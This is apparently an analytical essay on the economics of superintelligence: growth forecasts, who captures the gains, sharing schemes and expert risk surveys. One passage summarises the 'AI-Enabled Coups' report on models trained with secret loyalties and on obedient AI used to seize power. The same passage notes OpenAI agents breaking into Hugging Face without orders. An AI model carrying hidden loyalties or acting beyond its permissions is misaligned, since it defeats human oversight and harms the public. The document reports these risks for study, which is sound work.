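These figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work machines have taken over since the mid-twentieth century. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each year, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

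Some weak links may also last because people want them to. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that machines may not take over soon include running a kindergarten and sitting with a confused patient at night. A superintelligence with a good robot might do either well, but parents might still want a human teacher. Laws could also keep machines out of jobs such as judging court cases. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI and growth, doesn't yet include such rules.

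Weak links don't limit AI's harms the way they limit its benefits, and Jones argues that they may even make the risks arrive sooner. An economy has to fix nearly all of its weak links to get the full benefit of AI, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system. A system that is superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else could therefore add little to economic output and still do a lot of damage.

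### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report by the economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) for the research organisation RAND, estimates the difference between AI that assists people and AI that replaces them. It compares two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but can't work alone. In "Agent World", AI agents do any job themselves, including research, and firms can run more of them by buying more computing power.

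He ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. For example, one AI agent might do the work of one to ten workers, and society might spend 0.3% to 10% of its output on computers for AI.

| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 points in the median run. By 2045 it was on average 3.6 times as large, but a few runs with explosive growth raised that average considerably. With steady growth of 5.8% in one economy and 2.0% in the other, the first would be only 2.1 times as large as the second after twenty years. With the median gap of 2.6 points, it would be about 1.7 times as large. In 2% of runs, Agent World did slightly worse than Tool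 World because its agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

Sytsma says that the direction of the result follows from the design. Unlike Agent World, Tool World can't grow much faster than its supply of human workers and researchers allows. He also assumes that an AI agent is a perfect substitute for a worker, so Agent World has none of Jones and Tonetti's weak links between human and machine labour. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power can support affected the results most. He let this number vary by a factor of a thousand, a range he calls highly speculative.

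Sytsma describes the results as an upper bound on the economic upside because he assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adapts to them without friction. But the bound applies only to agents within the ranges he modeled. No agent in the model does the ordinary work of more than ten people or the research of more than twenty, so the model leaves out much of what people mean by superintelligence. Even so, in some runs Agent World's economy ended up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's.

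### Estimates of explosive growth

Several recent papers find that an explosion could come much sooner than Jones and Tonetti think. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors that help one another. Better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research, while the extra output pays for more of both. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

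Estimates of the returns to AI research also suggest that the benefits could be large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's finding that each doubling of research effort has produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of AI progress. If AI did all the research and those returns held, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. Productivity gains so far are too small for an intelligence explosion, according to both the paper and Cunningham and colleagues, though newer systems are probably getting close.

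Both results assume that some kind of research is completely automated, which no company has reported. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why nearly complete automation may not be enough. If a few essential steps still need people, the people become the limit and growth slows. Better models would also still face the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

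Other critics think the weak-link model is too pessimistic because it treats AI like any earlier machine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks together, while a real company would direct its research at whichever task was holding it back. This objection is strong because when a task becomes a bottleneck, its share of costs rises, and so does the reward for automating it. Coey also notes that the model doesn't separately represent AI that improves AI. He concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

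Growth forecasts differ widely. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

All of these models assume that somebody will buy the output. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines that labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5% and that the owners of machines spend only a fifth of what they receive. In his example, output falls by almost half, although the economy could produce far more than before. He doesn't expect this to happen, because the owners would have to stop wanting new things and finding worthwhile investments, and governments would have to do nothing while most people lost their incomes. He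 thinks weak demand is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it.

### What output leaves out

Even a correct forecast of output would be a poor measure of the benefits. Imas illustrates this with the history of lighting, an example from the economist Luis Garicano. In 1800, lighting a home cost a day's wage. By the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000, but people didn't buy 40,000 times as much, so lighting shrank to a tiny part of the economy. Almost everyone now has all the light they want, but output figures hardly reflect that benefit.

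Longer life is even harder to see in economic output statistics. A cheap pill that prevented dementia could reduce measured output at first, because families would stop paying for years of care. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2002 that the extra years Americans gained during the twentieth century were worth about as much to them as the measured growth in everything else they consumed.

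Income comparisons also miss the value of new goods. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world at the time, died in 1836 of an infection that a few dollars' worth of antibiotics would probably cure today. Comparing his income with a modern worker's doesn't capture this difference, because he couldn't have bought antibiotics at any price. If a superintelligence invented things as useful as antibiotics, comparing our incomes with those of people who had them would also miss the value of those inventions.

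The size of the benefits also depends on how we count people who don't exist yet. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so finding a cure forty years sooner would prevent or postpone about 400 million deaths. People born after humans would have found the cure anyway would gain little. But a change that would never otherwise have happened helps every later generation. Its value depends on how many people there will be and on how much weight we give their interests today, and we can't determine that weight by measurement. If the weight falls by 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. If it doesn't fall at all, the distant future could outweigh everything else.

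### No agreed ceiling

The benefits don't have even the trivial upper bound that deaths have, because people can live longer and more of them can be born.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would exhaust this in about 31 years, while growth of 2% would take four centuries. So growth of 30% couldn't last long on Earth, but the economy would be thousands of times larger before it stopped. The energy supply limits output only if output needs energy, and some of the most valuable goods need hardly any, such as a vaccine dose, which weighs less than a gram and can save a life.

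Economists also don't know which tasks will always need people, how well other tasks can substitute for those, or how quickly research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues can't say whether growing difficulty is already slowing AI research or whether automated researchers will first speed it up dramatically.

The benefit of solving one specific problem is easier to bound. A cure for one disease can't save more people than the disease would kill, and a faster way to design chips can't save more time than chip design takes. Adding up such limits gives a ceiling on the benefits of solving a list of known problems, but it leaves out anything nobody has thought of yet, as antibiotics would have been in 1836.

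## Who would receive the benefits

Suppose a superintelligence designed a pill that cost $10 to make and was worth $10,000 to each patient. A sole seller could charge $9,000 and keep $8,990 of the gain. If ten companies sold the pill, competition would push the price towards $10, and patients would keep nearly all of the gain. Economists call the patients' part "consumer surplus" and call the sole seller's extra income "rent".

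The creators of a superintelligence would be the founders, staff and investors of the company that built it and, more loosely, the country where the company operates. They could keep most of the gain only if they controlled the system. A misaligned superintelligence that had taken control would have no reason to give them any of it.

### High fixed costs and few sellers

Training a leading model is expensive, but running another copy costs only the chips and electricity it uses. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within a year, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A new rival would have to spend heavily before selling anything, and price competition might then keep it from recovering the money. Industries with such costs tend to end up with few firms.

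O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Windfall Clause* that general systems give a company active in many fields an advantage over specialists, because what a model learns in one field can help it in another. If skills transfer poorly, they expect a separate monopoly in each industry instead. Distance doesn't protect local competitors, because customers can use a model from anywhere. Carvalho (2025) concludes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that a few companies in Silicon Valley and China could control a large part of the world's "cognitive labor force".

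In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model what happens when a country imports AI from a foreign monopolist. In a simplified version, a firm pays a worker $60,000 for a job that AI can do for $5,000 in computing. The supplier could charge almost $60,000 if wages stayed the same, but if displaced workers can earn only $40,000 elsewhere, the firm could rehire them for little more than that, which limits the supplier's price to about $40,000. The foreign supplier then makes $35,000, while the country gains nothing because the firm's $20,000 saving is offset by the worker's $20,000 loss.

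The supplier can also charge a fixed access fee in addition to the price per use. Athey and Scott Morton find that capping either charge just shifts the rent to the other, so a regulator would have to control both. If several suppliers competed, the price in the example would fall towards $5,000 and the importing country would keep most of the gain.

### Keeping the best system in-house

A developer doesn't have to sell its best system. The Medallion Fund, which trades using mathematical models, stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993, and its profits have since gone mostly to the staff of the firm that runs it. A company with a superintelligence could likewise use it to trade, design drugs or build better AI.

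AI companies already do some of this. For example, Anthropic's acceleration was clearest in models it hadn't released. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Holding a model back is expensive, though. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion from subscriptions and usage fees in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 13 times as much as a year earlier. Without customers, it would need another way to pay for its chips. Holding a model back makes commercial sense only if the company can earn more by using the model than by selling access to it, or if the lead is worth more than the lost sales.

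### A lead that widens

The value of a lead depends on the pattern of growth. Tom Davidson examines this for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, a lead stays the same relative size. If two economies grow by 3% a year and one is a year ahead, the leader's output is always 1.03 times the other's.

Like some of the growth modellers, Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all the work. (He notes that most economists don't expect much acceleration.) He illustrates this with curves that follow the equation

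dy/dt = ky²

where y is a country's output and k is a constant. This is the equation for self-improvement with r = 2. Its solution is y = 1/(kτ), where τ (tau) is the time left until the curve turns vertical. A country one year behind has τ + 1 years left, so the leader's output is 1 + 1/τ times as large.

| Time until the leader's curve turns vertical | Leader's output divided by follower's | Time the leader takes to double its output |
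|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.25 | 2 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 6 months |
| 0.1 years | 11 | 18 days |
| 0.01 years | 101 | Under 2 days |

The follower is always one year behind, but the leader grows faster and faster, so that year represents more and more growth. The largest ratios occur only if the economy doubles in days. Davidson thinks output could double in weeks at the limits of technology. But if growth levels off, the follower reaches the same plateau a year later and the gap closes. A leader could make its advantage permanent by taking something scarce before then. Davidson's main example is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

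Davidson then considers what could stop a leader. Countries that trade with one another grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same AI, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

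No country can make advanced chips entirely by itself, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines it falling to a third of its previous level everywhere for a while. A leading country might accept this if its economy would soon be doubling at least once a year, or it might separate from its trading partners gradually.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, included a graph of how its results improved with more computing. The graph alone made such systems easier for others to build. Customers can train their own models on the output of a model they pay to use, and a rival can buy a robot and take it apart. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest,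 but only with a concerted effort to block copying, which he isn't sure it would make.

Who gets the money also depends on competition within the leading country. Davidson imagines American AI systems showing workers in German factories how to build robots. If only one American company sells such AI, it can take most of the gain, but if several compete, the German factory owners might get it instead.

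A single company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of this capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson earlier estimated one doubling a year for the period just after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion. He has since written that the company might by then have much better AI than this estimate assumed. He considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the world.

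### RAND's model of lasting leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when an early lead in AGI lasts. The RAND report, published after Sytsma's Tool World and Agent World study, follows two blocs of countries for 20 years. One bloc has a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and the model tracks the gaps between the two in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and the hardware they have to run it.

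Copying and catch-up investment shrink these gaps. They widen because using AI more provides experience that improves it, better AI leads to wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. When hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't directly speed up its own improvement, the lead grows if the product of the first two effects' strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. For example, if each gap would otherwise close at 20% a year, the product of the rates is 0.04. The follower then catches up if both effects have a strength of 0.1, which gives a product of 0.01, but the leader pulls away if both have a strength of 0.3, which gives 0.09.

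Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In the table, "fast" investment means that capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
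| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a self-reinforcing technology lead, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew the strength of that effect uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of all runs. He set the upper limit partly by assuming, for simplicity, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. If the range had stopped at zero, gaps that large would have been rare.

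The model is more useful for judging when a follower could still respond. Sytsma tested restrictions on chips and supply chains, starting them once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of the runs with it. The restrictions worked better when they began earlier. He assumes that AI is safe and can fully replace human labour, and he leaves out alliances and other political responses.

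### From wages to owners

Within a leading country, much of the gain might go to owners of capital rather than workers. Workers currently receive more than half of national income in most rich countries. When a machine takes over a job, the payment for that work goes to the machine's owner. Athey and Scott Morton quote a forecast by Nordhaus that capital will eventually receive nearly all income, while labour income still grows very fast despite its tiny share. They reply that this helps workers only if what capital produces becomes cheap.

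Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, expect AI to affect workers very differently. In their model, wages fall for people whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff. Wages rise in line with total output for people who use AI but neither compete with it nor build it, such as doctors and teachers. Wages rise faster than output for the engineers and researchers who build it. A monopolist would charge more for AI, so it would spread more slowly. That would displace fewer workers and keep wages more equal, but the economy would produce less.

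A superintelligence could also replace the engineers, who gain most in Jackson and Kanik's model. The owners of AI and chips would then presumably collect the engineers' share, but these owners need not be AI's creators. If AI became cheap and plentiful, the rent would go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as land or energy.

### Doing without workers and soldiers

Governments and employers have reasons to share income with people they depend on, because strikes can close factories and states want healthy recruits and educated taxpayers. Carvalho argues that with AI and robots, a country's output and military strength could stop depending on its population. The country's elites would then have less reason to pay for public education or support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely worst case.

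Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because oil can fund a government without much work from its citizens. Several are autocracies, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, shares its oil wealth widely. This suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives make a large difference.

A small group might also use AI to take power outright. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, which might then pass the loyalty on to its successors. Or a few people at a company could have sole use of the best system for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

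Coups have often failed because people refused to take part. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of the elite units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient machines would remove that obstacle. But no army today has enough robots to replace its soldiers, so a plotter would still need them. The plotter would also need reliable control of the AI, which developers don't yet have. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend having AI systems independently checked for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones.

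### What innovators have kept in the past

Judging by history, innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He thought their share started at about 7% and shrank by about 20% a year as others copied their work.

To see how the two figures combine, suppose an innovation yields the same benefit every year for ever, and that a benefit n years away counts for e^(−0.09n) of one today. If a is the innovator's initial share and d is the yearly rate at which it shrinks, the innovator keeps

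a × 0.09 / (0.09 + d)

of the total value. With a = 7% and d = 0.20, this gives Nordhaus's 2.2%. (The discount rate of 9% is a choice that reproduces his result.)

| Initial share | Shrinks at 50% a year | 20% a year | 5% a year | Never shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 15.5% | 32% | 50% |

A company that started with half the value and was hard to copy could keep about 15 times Nordhaus's figure. His estimate is also an average for the whole business economy outside farming, inferred from profits and productivity. That average includes innovators who earned nothing, so a few others could have kept a great deal.

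### Prices and competition in AI

Competition in AI has so far favoured buyers. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen at least fivefold a year. A developer's power to charge for any particular ability therefore shrinks much faster than the 20% a year in Nordhaus's estimate.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, add to the pressure on prices. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Davidson mentions DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. Users still have to pay for chips to run such a model, but several companies can offer the same one, which keeps the price close to the cost of running it.

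The lead has also changed hands often. Between March and August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held first place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. But three companies can take turns leading without open competition, and all three could earn high profits while they do.

A short lag between developers may not protect buyers if growth accelerates. Davidson's equation implies that a developer three months behind the leader has 94% of the leader's output four years before the leader's growth curve becomes vertical, but only 29% when that point is 0.1 years away. Open-weight competition also requires somebody to keep giving away models that are very expensive to train.

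### What Anthropic's flotation shows

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The widely quoted $2 trillion valuation comes from the first trades, at $111.50 a share. The shares closed at $97.17, valuing the company at nearly $1.8 trillion, based on figures in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

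Anthropic's sales at the end of October would amount to $81 billion over a full year, but it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Analysts at Goldman Sachs don't expect it to generate more cash than it spends over a year until 2030. For now, much of the money goes to its suppliers. In the first half of 2026, it spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than half of its $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

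Investors are paying for profits they expect later. At 25 times yearly profit, a generous but not unusual price, a company worth $1.8 trillion would need to earn about $70 billion a year, or 0.07% of world output, which Sytsma puts at about $100 trillion. A company that earned 1% of world output would be worth $25 trillion at the same multiple. If Anthropic's shares had value only in that case, their price would imply a probability of about 7%, or about 18% if the profits were ten years away and investors wanted a 10% annual return. So investors expect a very profitable company, but the price doesn't suggest that most of them expect it to capture a large part of the world economy.

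Share prices, however, are a poor guide to the more extreme outcomes. A share is worthless to its owner if a misaligned AI takes control or a government seizes the company, so its price is weak evidence of how likely either is. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) also mentions fears of an AI bubble. Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers and customers, and critics worry that this circular flow of money has inflated valuations.

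Ownership of Anthropic is concentrated. Amazon holds nearly 15% of the shares and Google about 13%. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares. That is roughly a tenth of the company, and was worth about $165 billion at the first day's closing price. The founders also own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, which is supposed to look beyond profit, chooses most of the board, but Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

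None of this measures what Anthropic's customers gain. A firm that pays $100,000 a year for Claude presumably expects it to be worth more than that, but nobody has published a reliable total of customers' gains. Without one, even exact revenue and profit figures can't show whether Anthropic keeps 2% or 50% of the value it creates.

### A product that can replace its customers

Nordhaus's figure comes from an economy in which most innovators sold tools to other businesses. A company that made better looms sold them to many mills, and competition among the mills made cloth cheaper. The owner of a superintelligence could use it to run a mill, and might never need to sell it to mill owners.

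According to Mint, Anthropic in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion in its prospectus, the estimated value of the work that the world's knowledge workers did in 2025. Suppose AI could do all of this work for $4 trillion. Under strong competition, AI companies would charge little more than $4 trillion, and buyers would save almost $36 trillion. A monopolist could charge close to $40 trillion and keep most of the saving. The displaced workers would lose their pay in both cases, but under competition they could buy things more cheaply.

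Replacing its customers doesn't by itself let a company keep all the value. If two companies with superintelligences both run textile mills, each can win business by cutting prices, so people who buy clothes still benefit. Nordhaus's figure could be roughly right if several developers reached superintelligence at about the same time and competed. It would be far too low if one developer stayed ahead, because it would start with a large share of the value and nobody would copy it soon. Even with competition, low prices would be of little use to most people if they lost their wages and received nothing in return.

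### Schemes for sharing the gains

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise, the Windfall Clause, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. What a company owes depends on its profit as a share of world output. The table shows an example they drew up, with amounts for a world economy of $100 trillion.

| Part of the yearly profit | Amount | Share given away |
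|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Up to $100 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last trillion, or about 10% of its profit overall. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Because a windfall is unlikely, the promise costs a company little when it signs, and signing might win public goodwill or make foreign governments less likely to seize the company's property.

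Anthropic's accounts show that profit can be a poor measure of a windfall. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of this, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly because Anthropic's valuation had risen. Under a clause based on profit, that rise would have counted as a loss. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using market value instead, but a company might then owe money in a year without profits. A company could also delay payment for years by reinvesting everything it earned. And the clause is voluntary, so the companies most determined to keep their gains are the least likely to sign it.

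A government can tax the company without its consent. Jackson and Kanik calculate that a tax on a monopolist's profits could eventually keep displaced workers as well off as they were before AI. Early on, the tax would raise too little, because workers start losing income before the profits are large, so the government would also have to tax the engineers whose wages were rising. Giving displaced workers an equal share of the growth would take a tax rate that kept rising as AI improved. But taxes mainly benefit people in the country that collects them. A country that imports all its AI can't easily tax the supplier's profits, which go abroad in Athey and Scott Morton's model.

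A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. In 2021 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed that large American companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. At a valuation of $1.8 trillion, Anthropic would contribute $45 billion a year, or about $130 for each American. A company would have to be worth $25 trillion for the payment to reach about $1,800. Politicians can also reduce such payments, and since 2016 Alaska's dividends have often been smaller than the traditional formula would give.

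Founders can give their money away too. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their personal shares to philanthropy, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. At the first day's closing price, those shares would be worth about $130 billion, or $16 for each person in the world, and the founders would choose who received the money.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares that have no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It still appoints the board.

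The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so the public didn't lose everything. But the cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become enormously valuable, and the company removed it before that could happen. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and allowed it after winning some concessions. A law or a contract with an outside party would be harder to undo, but somebody would still have to enforce it. In Carvalho's worst case, the people who owed the money would no longer need the workers who were supposed to receive it.

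## What experts expect

Researchers have asked people who work on AI to estimate how likely superintelligence is to turn out well or badly, because no calculation or historical case gives that probability.

### AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It asks when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a higher standard than AGI but much lower than DeepMind's standard for superintelligence.

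| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which they gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly all the test results and incidents of the past two years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for people to survey.

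In one question, respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median answers in 2016, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (They add up to only 80% because each is a separate median.)

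Many respondents take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group, about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

AI Impacts also asks directly how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. Both figures also cover outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

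A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. About three quarters put it at 1% or higher, which is a lot for an outcome this bad, so Hanania goes a little too far when he concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, because both are far too high. Another pointed out that some of the low estimates probably assume that governments will step in, and any that do can't be used to argue that governments don't need to.

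The answers also depend on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date was 2098 rather than 2042. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, the 10% estimate for extinction or disempowerment is not precise either.

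Nine in ten of the researchers invited didn't reply. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the 2023 survey. AI Impacts took steps to reduce this kind of bias, but nobody knows what those who didn't reply would have said. If, at the extreme, everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation had answered 1%, the mean would have fallen from 18% to under 3%.

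Even among those who answered, more people worried about misinformation and inequality than about takeover by machines. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, around 70% about growing inequality, and 46% about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI scientists an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio notes that these results are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry mostly about something else.

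### Smaller and newer polls

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 and asked about superintelligence by name. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25 years. About 6% thought it already existed, so some must have understood the term very loosely. Just under half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad, including 10% who expected it to be extremely bad. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

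The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60–80%. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said too little was known to give an estimate. Surveys that ask everyone for a number tend to leave out this last answer.

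Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. He warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes polls of experts, so agreement among 241 models is little more evidence than one model's answer. Human experts are more independent, but they read one another's essays and know the published figures, so an average of their answers contains less separate evidence than the number of respondents suggests.

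### A ranking of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of harm from AI over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and spreading itself to other computers.

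The threshold for a catastrophe was not very high. More than a million deaths would count, as would the collapse of democracy around the world or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina alone did that much damage in 2005. Saeri and colleagues accept that these outcomes may not be equally bad, and that experts who gave the same number could have had quite different events in mind.

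The 18 figures can't be combined into one overall probability because a single event can belong to several categories. An AI-designed virus, for example, might count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If each category had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 categories described the same event.

The study is more useful for comparing risks, and it is some of the best survey evidence on who might gain. The panel ranked concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits, which the study treats as a single category, among the five most severe risks. They gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if people took practical precautions. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 23.5% of the experts put it in their top three concerns, second only to weapons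 and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If they had picked three risks at random, the expected figure for each would be 12.5%. The experts therefore took this risk seriously, although about three quarters of them left it out of their top three.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design, and two bank employees sat on the panel. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results.

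### What the two camps disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied why informed people reach such different conclusions. They took interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, and used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises. They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values. For each pair of guests with opposite conclusions, they then used the models to find premises that could not both be true.

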